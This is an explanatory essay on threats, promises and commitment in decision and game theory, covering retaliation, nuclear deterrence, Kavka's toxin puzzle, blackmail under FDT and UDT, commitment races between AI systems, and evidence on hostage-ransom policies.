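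Under the ordinary revelation principle, a fast worker must earn enough that she has no reason to claim to be slow. That requirement doesn't apply here, because players can prove what they disclose and cannot fake it. This can hurt the worker who discloses. If the employer's device refuses to hire anyone who won't prove her speed, a fast worker may get the high quota at a wage of 3, which leaves her no net gain. A wage of 14 is also possible. The theorem shows which bargains the devices could support, but the two sides still have to settle on one.

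Such conditions can also be circular, with each side waiting to see whether the other will disclose. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking only whether the other device is the exact one the plan specifies, so they would reject a device that behaves identically but is written differently.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's second theorem loosens this by using programs that simulate each other. With a small probability *ε*, a program discloses without checking. Otherwise it discloses only if the simulation shows that the other program would disclose and keep to the plan. A shared random signal makes the unconditional disclosures happen together, so the chain of simulations within simulations eventually stops. The drawback is that cheating sometimes goes unpunished. If *u* is the most that any player can earn in the game, nobody can gain more than *u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1) by cheating. With *ε*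 at 1% and *u* at 100, this limit is about 2.

All this assumes that each side can be sure the program it has read is the one that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton accepted that neither human institutions nor present AI systems are transparent enough, or can commit themselves firmly enough, to meet the theorem's conditions. A government, for instance, can show another government its written orders but can't prove that its generals will follow them.

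Reading a program may also reveal the private information it was meant to protect. They suggested keeping that information in a separate part of the code, or running copies of both programs in a sealed environment that releases only their decisions and deletes its contents if either copy tries to leak anything else. Even then, they thought that AI systems trained by different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers had worked together to make that possible.

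## Threats to retaliate against theft and attack

In an example from the Alignment Forum's page on updateless decision theory, Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose that a theft would leave Alice worse off by 10, and that retaliating would leave her worse off by a further 15 through lost time, bruises and trouble with the police. Beating Bob up won't bring her property back, so once he has stolen it, she is better off not retaliating.

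Before the theft, she also has to consider what Bob expects. Suppose he knows her well. He steals with probability 0.9 if she would let a theft go, but with probability 0.05 if she would retaliate, because he is occasionally too drunk or desperate to care.

| Alice's policy | Chance of a theft | Loss if there is a theft | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it go | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Retaliate | 5% | 25 | 1.25 |

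A policy of retaliating is much better for Alice, although each act of retaliation makes her 15 worse off. It stops being better if the theft rate under it exceeds 36%, since at that rate her expected loss is 0.36 × 25 = 9, the same as without retaliation. The threat therefore has to prevent more than 60% of the thefts that would otherwise happen. If retaliating made her only 5 worse off, it would have to prevent just over a third. These calculations leave out Bob's injuries, and someone who cared about those would want the threat to prevent more thefts before adopting it.

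### Why Bob may not believe her

Suppose Bob never steals from anyone who would retaliate. Then Alice's plan to retaliate and Bob's decision not to steal form a Nash equilibrium. But like the union's strike threat, her plan is not subgame-perfect, because if Bob did steal, she would lose 25 by retaliating and only 10 by doing nothing. Standard game theory therefore predicts that Bob will steal and Alice will do nothing.

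Alice's plan to retaliate is even harder to defend if Bob occasionally steals anyway. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's behaviour as fixed. If Alice assumes Bob will steal 5% of the time whatever she does, she loses 0.5 on average by letting thefts go and 1.25 by retaliating, so she should let them go. But Bob seldom steals because he expects her to retaliate. Updateless decision theory takes this into account, so it favours a policy of retaliating if thefts under that policy are rare enough.

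If other people might steal from Alice later, she may have an ordinary reason to punish Bob, which is to deter them. The hard case is when nobody else will hear about the punishment and she will never see Bob again.

### What threats and promises cost

Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people give something up for a promise when it works and for a threat when it fails. The manager who promises to spare employees who confess gives up 2 for each confession the promise brings, or 200 for 100 confessions. If Alice's threat is tested 100 times, she gives up nothing in the 95 cases where Bob leaves her property alone and a total of 75 by retaliating in the other five.

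For the same reason, an excessive promise wastes more than an excessive threat. A manager who promises a bonus for confessing, when mercy alone would have been enough, pays it unnecessarily every time someone confesses. But if Alice threatens to break Bob's legs when threatening a black eye would have deterred him, she loses nothing by the excess as long as he stays away.

Every confession lets the staff see whether the manager keeps her word. But while Alice's threat is working, nobody can tell whether she would carry it out, so she may be tempted to bluff, and Bob may suspect that she is bluffing.

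Because threats sometimes fail, Alice has a reason to threaten no more than she needs to. Suppose Bob gains 10 by stealing and loses 40 if she beats him up. She could tell him that after a theft she will draw lots and retaliate with a probability of 30%. He would then lose an average of 12 from retaliation, which is more than the 10 he gains, so he should still leave her property alone. If theft still happens 5% of the time, her average loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.73.

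Schelling worked out the general rule. Measure Bob's payoffs so that he gets 0 if he does not steal, 1 if he steals and escapes punishment, and −*X* if he steals and she retaliates. The threat deters him if the probability of retaliation is above

1/(1 + *X*)

and she should set it only just above that. In the example *X* is 3, so the minimum is 25%. The rule assumes that the threat's failures have nothing to do with its size. As Schelling noted, that suits a world in which some burglars steal for money and others for fun, whatever the penalty. If burglars differ by degrees in how much they fear punishment, a smaller threat will deter fewer of them.

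### Intending what it would be wrong to do

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to launch one in return. Schelling wrote in 1966 that deterrence does not always favour the side that seems fully rational and cool-headed. Zagare (2023), a critic of this tradition, summed up its view as "it was rational to be irrational". He called such theories logically inconsistent and complained that people can use them to support almost any conclusion, including opposite policies.

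His complaint is fair against a theory that assumes leaders always do what is best at the time, yet relies on them to retaliate when retaliating is not best. But we can consistently say that a leader might gain by being someone who would retaliate, just as we can say this of Alice.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) considered whether such a leader would be acting rightly. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through spies or leaks. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the world afterwards. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and Kavka took the moral reasons against retaliating to be conclusive.

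But the intention will very probably prevent the attack, so the risk of having to retaliate is small. The attack would also do at least roughly as much harm as the retaliation. Kavka therefore concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

That contradicts a principle most people accept without argument, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. If a man sets out to murder someone and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. Kavka answered that the would-be murderer wants to do what he intends, while the nation forms its intention hoping never to act on it. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but the intention to retaliate also changes what the rival does, and Kavka argued that we have to count that effect when we judge it.

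Even if it is right to intend to retaliate, a good and rational leader may be unable to form that intention. He knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Because he is good, he gives those reasons their full weight, and because he is rational, he doesn't intend to act against them. Kavka thought such a leader could pledge to retaliate, but that this would only amount to trying to form the intention. A vengeful leader wouldn't have this difficulty, so he can do the right thing in this situation when a good and rational leader can't.

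The good leader could give the decision to somebody known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, he might have to make himself a worse person, perhaps through re-education that he hopes will change his values. Kavka compared this with a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

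The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because someone who acts justifiably keeps his integrity. Kavka replied that a person can be justified in starting a process that will make him less virtuous later. The reply seems right, since the leader may deserve a different judgement after the programme than when he signed up for it.

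Someone who holds that only a person's character and will matter morally can reject Kavka's conclusions. Kavka thought this view too one-sided. He also acknowledged that few real situations would meet his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

### The toxin puzzle

We can more easily consider whether anyone can form such an intention if we leave out the moral issue. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the time to drink.

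A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so you have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink and that you act on your reasons, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka thinks that drinking would not be rational and that this makes the intention hard to form, however much you want the money.

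The hitchhiker faces a similar problem, since he benefits from the driver's prediction before he has to pay. But the driver wants her fee, while the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink. If you sincerely intend at midnight to drink and change your mind at noon, the billionaire has made no mistake and you have cheated nobody, so you don't owe it to him to drink.

The philosopher David Gauthier would drink the toxin because he thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how our lives go, including the acts it makes possible (*Assure and Threaten*, 1994). Someone who reconsiders tomorrow and looks only at what lies ahead will not drink, and if he knows that about himself, he cannot get the million, whereas someone who sticks to worthwhile commitments can.

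Gauthier also imagined a device that straps you to a couch overnight and releases the toxin into your mouth at the appointed time. If the device would convince the billionaire, you would surely accept a night's misery as well as a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier thought it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink and avoid the night on the couch.

But once you are on the couch you have no choice left, whereas someone who has only decided to drink still has to do it. The comparison shows that being able to bind yourself by deciding would be valuable, but not that people can do this or that they would still have a reason to drink once they had the money.

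Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about the puzzle. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best action, but judged its result irrational and concluded that the model was useless to a rational player.

### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

In 1984 Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in the same way. MacIntosh explained in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that Gauthier began with cases in which intending an act is best for an agent but performing it is not. Gauthier argued that the intention is then rational, and inferred from this that the act is rational too. On this view, if Alice was right to threaten Bob, and he commits the kind of theft she had in mind, she should beat him up. This would explain how a rational person can make a sincere threat, since she expects to have a good reason to carry it out.

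In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. Gauthier had said that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the actions it requires. Lewis answered that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he could approve of the first and condemn the second without contradicting himself.

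In a footnote, Lewis offered Gauthier a better argument. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself a motive to act on it, such as a desire for revenge. Retaliating would then satisfy that desire, so it seems rational. Lewis replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with everything else you want.

Lewis applied the same approach to people. Suppose the officers who control a country's missiles have protected it by becoming ready to commit a useless massacre. He thought we could admire them for protecting the country and also condemn them for being ready to commit the massacre. He saw no need for an overall verdict on them.

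Lewis's answer to the charge of inconsistency succeeds, but it doesn't help anyone make a sincere threat. If Alice agrees with him, she already knows she will think it wrong to retaliate, and Bob may know this too. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour raised a related difficulty for Gauthier. They thought his way of calculating the value of deterrence made sense only if a precommitment ensured that the retaliator would carry out her threats.

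By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about part of his case, because he had come to see an important difference between threats and assurances. In one example, a farmer wants his neighbour to help with his harvest next week and offers to help with the neighbour's the week after. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Gauthier thought the farmer should still keep his word, because even after returning the favour he will be better off than if he had made no offer and harvested alone.

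Alice cannot say the same after Bob has stolen from her. If she carries out her threat, she loses 25 in all, whereas she could have lost at most 10 if she had made no threat. She now knows that making the threat was a mistake in this case, however sensible it was beforehand. The farmer learns no such thing when his neighbour helps him, because he wanted that help. On Gauthier's revised view, Alice therefore shouldn't carry out a single threat once it has failed, and if she knows this, she cannot sincerely make one.

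She can still rationally adopt a general policy of making threats and carrying them out. Suppose she expects Bob, or people like him, to have 100 chances to steal from her. She would lose about 900 in all without the policy and about 125 with it. When one threat fails, she can spend 15 on retaliating and still be far better off than she would be without the policy. Gauthier's own example was a firm that always retaliates when a competitor cuts its prices.

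But if she would lose 1,000 by retaliating once, that would wipe out everything the policy had saved. She would then do better to abandon the policy, and if she foresees this, she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier called such threats "apocalyptic" and ruled them out however unlikely they were to fail. All-out nuclear retaliation is the obvious candidate, so his revised theory gives nuclear deterrence much less support than he gave it in 1984.

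### What a retaliator would know

Lewis thought the paradox was good fun for philosophers but had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his country practised. It arises only if the person deciding knows that retaliation would be useless, and he argued that nobody could know that during a nuclear war. An American president would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some were, but not how much of the country would survive, which enemy weapons were still unfired, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He might reasonably counterattack in the hope of saving what was left.

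Lewis concluded that American leaders and officers needed only to intend to retaliate if it seemed right at the time, and only as far as it seemed right. He thought this would be deterrent enough, since even a strike confined to the enemy's unfired missiles would cause terrible destruction around them. If the leaders intended more, they were wicked and dangerous, but there was still no paradox, because they did not need that intention and should never have formed it.

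This depends on Lewis's judgement that Soviet leaders were cautious and easy to deter. It also depends on the retaliator having some country left to protect, or at least not knowing that he has none.

Britain plans for a nuclear attack that may leave very little to protect. It keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commander of every submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. These "letters of last resort" stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. According to public accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement, or put himself under an ally's command.

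The letters stop an enemy from escaping retaliation by killing the government first. But they are not the kind of commitment device that would help Alice, because the enemy never sees what is in them. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can order the commander to hold fire without losing deterrence, as long as nobody guesses. If the enemy can judge a prime minister's character well enough to guess, deterrence again depends on what the prime minister would really do.

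The letters also change the difficulty about forming an intention. A prime minister only has to write an order now, and doesn't have to predict what they will decide after an attack, since they will probably be dead. In Kavka's scheme, the commander is someone to whom a defender can pass the decision. But he has to choose whether to obey, and he may know less about what has happened than Lewis's president would.

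### Misreadings, accidents and losses too large to risk

Alice's policy also depends on how well Bob can predict her response. Suppose he correctly predicts whether she would retaliate with probability *a*, and steals 5% of the time if he thinks she would and 90% of the time if he thinks she wouldn't. Her average losses are then as follows.

| Bob's accuracy | Alice would retaliate | Alice would let it go |
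|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 11.88 | 4.75 |
| 75% | 6.56 | 6.88 |
| 90% | 3.38 | 8.15 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 9.00 |

Retaliating does better for Alice than letting a theft go only if Bob predicts her response correctly more than about 74% of the time. The hitchhiker's policy of paying needed a driver who was right only slightly more than half the time, because the ride was worth far more to him than the fee. Alice needs a more accurate predictor because she has more to lose from a mistake. When Bob wrongly expects her to let the theft go, he usually steals, and retaliating then adds to her losses. Letting thefts go also becomes more attractive when Bob makes mistakes, because she gains whenever he wrongly expects her to retaliate.

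Bob may also steal even though he correctly predicts that Alice will retaliate. Schelling listed other ways for a threat to fail. The person making it may misjudge what the other side wants or fail to communicate the threat in time. The other side may already have committed itself, or may be unable to comply. In all these cases, a firm commitment to retaliate guarantees the worst result for both.

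A threat can also take effect when the other side has done nothing wrong. Schelling's examples include a guard dog that bites passers-by and a gun that goes off before the burglar can surrender. In another, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can make his threat convincing only by driving dangerously, so he runs some risk of a crash even if the hitchhiker obeys at once.

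For a nuclear power, the equivalent accident is retaliating against an attack that never happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 10% chance of being attacked over some period if it would not retaliate and a 1% chance if it would. The attack is a loss of 100, and retaliating adds another 100, including the people it kills abroad. The expected loss is then 10 without the threat and 2 with it. But if a false alarm led the country to launch its missiles and the enemy to reply, the loss would be 200. A 4% chance of such a mistake over the same period would cancel the benefit of the threat.

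A machine that retaliates automatically makes the threat more credible, but it leaves no one to question a false alarm. An officer who might refuse to fire weakens the threat a little but may prevent a war that neither side wanted.

Even without accidents, the threat may not be worth making if retaliation would do enough harm. With the same figures, the threat does more harm than good on average once retaliation would add more than 900 to the loss, however reliably the country would retaliate. Kavka allowed that the fallout from retaliation might destroy the human race, but his argument for forming the intention to retaliate covers only retaliation that would do no more than roughly as much harm as the attack. Retaliation that seriously risks extinction may not meet that condition. It might then be wrong even to form the intention, and the country would have to rely on a smaller threat or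 a bluff.

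## Refusing to pay blackmailers

A threat benefits the person making it only if the target gives in, so people can protect themselves by being the kind who refuse, provided others can tell. Refusing has the same drawback as Alice's retaliation, because once the threat has arrived, giving in usually does the target less harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares worked through an example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once she starts the program she can't stop it herself. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. We'll assume for now that her predictions are always right. When the program starts, he gets a letter.

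Once he has the letter, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends paying, because $1,000 will stop the program and save him $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends paying, since learning that he had paid would be much better news than learning that he had refused. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows it is safe to start the program. If he were going to refuse, she would have predicted that and left him alone. Both theories therefore recommend paying for a device that binds him to refuse, if he can do so before she makes her prediction.

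Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory, gives the same result without a device. Under FDT, he chooses the output of his decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it, including in the blackmailer's prediction. If that output is to pay, she sends the letter and he loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, she doesn't send the letter and he loses nothing, so FDT recommends refusing.

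EDT can recommend paying even when nobody is making a threat. In another of their examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would send him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He writes only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has his letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, so EDT recommends it, although paying has no effect on whether the house has them. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

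### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay. She always sends the letter to people who really would pay, so they lose $1,000 each.

| Chance that she sends a refuser the letter | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |
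| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Refusing is the better policy only if she recognises refusers more than 99.9% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares recommended refusing at an error rate of 0.09% and paying at a slightly higher one. (They gave the higher rate as 0.011%, probably a slip for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%.)

In general, refusing is better if the chance of a mistaken letter is below the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened, so smaller demands are harder to resist. Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays a small fee for a large benefit, a blackmail target who refuses risks a large loss to save a small payment. If the blackmailer demanded $200,000 instead of $1,000, refusing would be better even if she misjudged almost one refuser in five.

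The blackmailer has her own reason to predict accurately, since each letter she sends to a refuser costs them both $1,000,000. If half of her possible targets would refuse, she breaks even when she misjudges one refuser in 1,000, and loses money if she misjudges more. Refusing stops being worthwhile for the target at the same error rate.

But if only one target in 100 would refuse, the other 99 pay her $99,000 in total. She can misjudge almost 10% of refusers and still make a profit, and a refuser could lose nearly $99,000 on average. Refusing gives someone little protection when nearly everyone else pays, because the blackmailer has little reason to check whether a particular target would pay.

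### When the letter comes anyway

At an error rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in 10,000 still get the letter. Each knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him, and that he will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares said he should still refuse, because people who would refuse do better on average.

He can't improve on the policy by refusing in general and paying only if a letter arrives. The blackmailer is trying to predict what he would do if a letter arrived, so she will treat him as someone who pays.

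Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the objection that someone who follows FDT acts under a delusion, as if he could control what the blackmailer has already predicted. They replied that CDT has a similar problem. If the world is deterministic, a person can take only one action, yet to follow CDT he must imagine taking others and compare the results.

That reply defends the way FDT compares options, but a critic can accept it and still think the man with the letter should pay. He knows he is one of the unlucky nine, so the average no longer describes his situation. It may have been rational for him to become someone who refuses to pay and still be irrational to refuse now, as Parfit said of the man who took the drug.

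### When the blackmailer commits too

So far the blackmailer has adapted to her target. She could instead commit herself to starting the program whatever he would do.

| | He would pay | He would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the letter only to people who would pay | She gains $1,000, he loses $1,000 | Nobody gains or loses |
| She sends the letter regardless | She gains $1,000, he loses $1,000 | Both lose $1,000,000 |

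If he learns of her commitment before he settles on a policy, he does best to pay. If she first learns that he is committed to refusing, she does best to leave him alone. So each wants to commit first and let the other find out. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, they lose $1,000,000 each.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, called this kind of contest a commitment race. He argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose, make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. They also give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is worth more. He compared the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window first will win, because the other driver sees that he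 can no longer swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In this argument, an agent commits "first" if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. This gives both sides a reason to commit before they have thought much about each other, which is also when they are most likely to commit to something foolish.

Even a commitment to resist bullies can cause a fight. Kokotajlo imagined two advanced AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but have slightly different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

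Suppose two farmers are dividing 100 units of water. The first could use all of it, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first farmer 67 and the second 33. If each farmer has committed to the rule that favours him, they demand 117 units in total, and each thinks the other is the bully.

One objection is that anybody clever enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo answered that they would be under pressure to commit before they had seen it. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He replied that reputation restrains people more than it might restrain AI systems, which could also bind themselves by changing their own code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He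 wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

### Whether a better decision theory would prevent the race

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that updateless agents would face the same danger. An updateless agent may avoid careless commitments, because it can keep thinking and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. But it still has a reason to ignore the other side's demands, because adjusting to them invites larger ones. When two updateless agents meet, each has chosen its policy without knowing the other's, so they are again playing a game of Chicken.

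Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each. A flexible country asks for half but settles for 20 if the other insists on 80. A firm country demands 80 and goes to war if refused, and each country loses 100 in a war.

| | Other country is flexible | Other country is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 50 | 20 |
| Firm | 80 | −100 |

Being firm is better for a country that is more than 80% sure the other is flexible. If each is 90% sure, each expects 62 from being firm and 47 from being flexible, so both are firm and they go to war. Neither has made a mistake in its calculations. A decision theory determines what a country should do given its beliefs about the other, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are right.

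A common answer is that each side should ask for a fair share and reject unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. In the example, a country facing a demand for 80 would give in slightly less than five times in six and otherwise fight. The country making the demand would then get slightly under 50 on average, so it would do no better than if it had asked for half.

DiGiovanni accepted that this works if the other side adopts the same policy or adjusts to it, but he saw no good reason to count on either. Even two agents with the same decision theory may have different evidence and start from different beliefs, so neither can infer that the other will reach the same policy. And an agent that refuses to adapt its policy to others, for fear of exploitation, should expect some of them to refuse for the same reason. If the other country is already committed to demanding 80, this policy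 leads to war about one time in six.

DiGiovanni found a similar weakness in a proposal by Yudkowsky. Under the proposal, if two sides disagree about what is fair, each makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until they agree. They waste something but avoid a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. However, one side may refuse to take part if it expects the other to back down when the alternative is a costly fight, because the procedure makes disagreement safer. The other side could promise not to demand more just because the procedure exists, but it would be hard to prove what it would otherwise have demanded.

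In the comments on the post, a user called interstice replied that one side might be able to read the other's program and see that it will reject a high demand, or might have evidence that most agents insist on roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both were possible. But the agent making the high demand could equally expect the others to read its program and give in. And if some agents are already committed to high demands, always insisting on fairness is risky.

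The same commenter doubted that people needed to work on this now, since future AI systems should be better at solving such problems. DiGiovanni answered that AI systems might have to bargain over high stakes before they were good at it, and that their designers might already have built bad commitments into them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that each side could resist the other's influence by not simulating the other side until after committing. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and now claims only that the proposal might stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

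DiGiovanni thought greedy demands would be less common than fair ones, because fewer agents accept them, and that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict. His argument shows that the risk of such conflict exists under any decision theory, but not how large it is.

### Ransom for hostages

Some governments refuse, as a policy, to pay kidnappers. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the kidnappers murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018) writes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Nixon's answer about one case then became general policy. Britain also refuses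 to make concessions, while France, Germany, Spain and some other European countries have paid.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. If refusing works as it does in mechanical blackmail, kidnappers should leave Americans and Britons alone. But the report counted at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. These totals don't adjust for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places.

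Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, instead studied how kidnappings changed over time in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler described paying for a hostage as "essentially trading one for one", because each payment leads kidnappers to take roughly one more person. He thought Americans would be the main target under any policy, but that kidnappers would have taken even more of them if the United States had paid.

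This is better evidence than a comparison of totals, but it isn't conclusive, because a war that lets kidnappers operate freely could increase the number of both kidnappings and successful negotiations. Jenkins, who had studied hostage cases since the early 1970s, thought the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping was stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it.

The harm to hostages from refusing to pay is easier to see. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

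Jihadists' hostility to the United States probably explains part of this difference. The French figures help separate the effect of hostility from that of refusing to pay, because France decided in 2010 to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's records, 12 came after that decision. But five of those 12 hostages died in rescue attempts or because a rescue was attempted or threatened, so refusing to pay doesn't account for all of the deaths.

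By a rough calculation, refusing to pay would not deter enough kidnappings to offset the lower release rate. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that pays and free 81. If paying leads to 87% more kidnappings, the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues, about 53 people would be kidnapped if the country refused to pay. At the American release rate, about 40 of them would not be freed, compared with 19 under the policy of paying. For refusal to do better, the kidnappers would have to free nearly 65% of the 53.

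This comparison probably overstates the harm of refusing, since jihadists would have killed some of the Americans under any policy. It also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money, which is a separate reason not to pay. But deterrence alone doesn't seem to make up for the harm to hostages. And when a government refuses, the hostages bear the loss, whereas in mechanical blackmail the target who refuses bears it.

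Jenkins gave three reasons why kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal. They may not know about it, which was probably true of the remote tribal groups and disturbed individuals behind 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. They may not believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon, and the government has generally allowed families and companies to pay ransoms. Finally, they may not care, because terrorists can use a hostage for publicity or as a shield against bombing, and some make demands they expect a government to reject so they can blame it for the hostage's murder. Many kidnappers also take whoever they can find, and a victim's nationality can't deter them if they learn it only afterwards.

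A policy of refusal can also redirect kidnappers to people who will pay. When Argentina's government refused to negotiate in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A law against all ransom payments might prevent this by binding companies and families too. Italy and Colombia tried such a ban for a while, with little apparent effect. Jenkins thought that a ban might lead people to pay in secret, and that few governments would want to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative.

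He found that kidnappings fell most reliably where the authorities caught kidnappers and broke up their groups. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. The blackmailer in the example avoids people who would refuse to pay because she would lose $1,000,000 if she blackmailed one of them. But a kidnapper whose demand fails may lose very little unless the police are likely to find him.

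## How updateless decision theory treats these cases

A firm can forbid its managers to punish confessions, and a traveller can sign a contract to pay for his ride. Without such a binding commitment, people who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) would drop a useful policy once they had benefited from it. Those who follow updateless decision theory (UDT) would keep to the policy even if nothing bound them.

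The computer engineer Wei Dai described updateless decision theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use that name.

### Choosing what a program returns

Dai asked his readers to imagine being a computer program, *S*, that can read its own code. It receives an input *X*, which contains everything it remembers and perceives, and must return an output *Y*. One consequence of returning *Y* is that anything that runs *S* on *X* gets *Y*. Dai also counted a less obvious consequence, which is that any other program that always gives the same answers as *S* will return *Y* too. Someone who predicts *S* by working through its reasoning is in effect running such a program.

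Dai treated the world as a larger program that may run *S* in several places. *S* looks for all of those places and returns the output that gives the larger program its best result.

The employee first predicts what the manager would do if he confessed. He confesses if he predicts that she would spare him, and otherwise hides the mistake. If he confesses, she then decides whether to spare him. Her way of deciding runs twice on the same input, first in his prediction and then in her actual decision. If he predicts perfectly, it gives the same answer both times, so when she considers the consequences of sparing him, she has to include his confession.

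Dai left two problems open. His program needs beliefs about mathematical facts it has no time to work out, such as what a complicated predictor will conclude, and he assumed that a "mathematical intuition" would supply them. He also assumed that someone could translate a person's wishes about the physical world into wishes about programs.

### The two rules side by side

Suppose an agent observes *o*. An agent that updates chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

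E(*U* | *o*, *a*)

Here *U* is how good the outcome is, E is its average, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and the bar means "given". EDT uses this rule. CDT replaces "given that I do *a*" with "if something outside the situation made me do *a*", so the act cannot be evidence about anything that came before it.

UDT chooses the policy *π* with the highest value of

E(*U* | *π*)

The agent then does whatever *π* prescribes for *o*. The average uses the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before the observation.

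For the manager who has just heard a confession, and whose employee predicts her perfectly, the two rules give these values:

| Rule | Punish | Spare |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 12 | 10 |
| Updateless | 0 | 10 |

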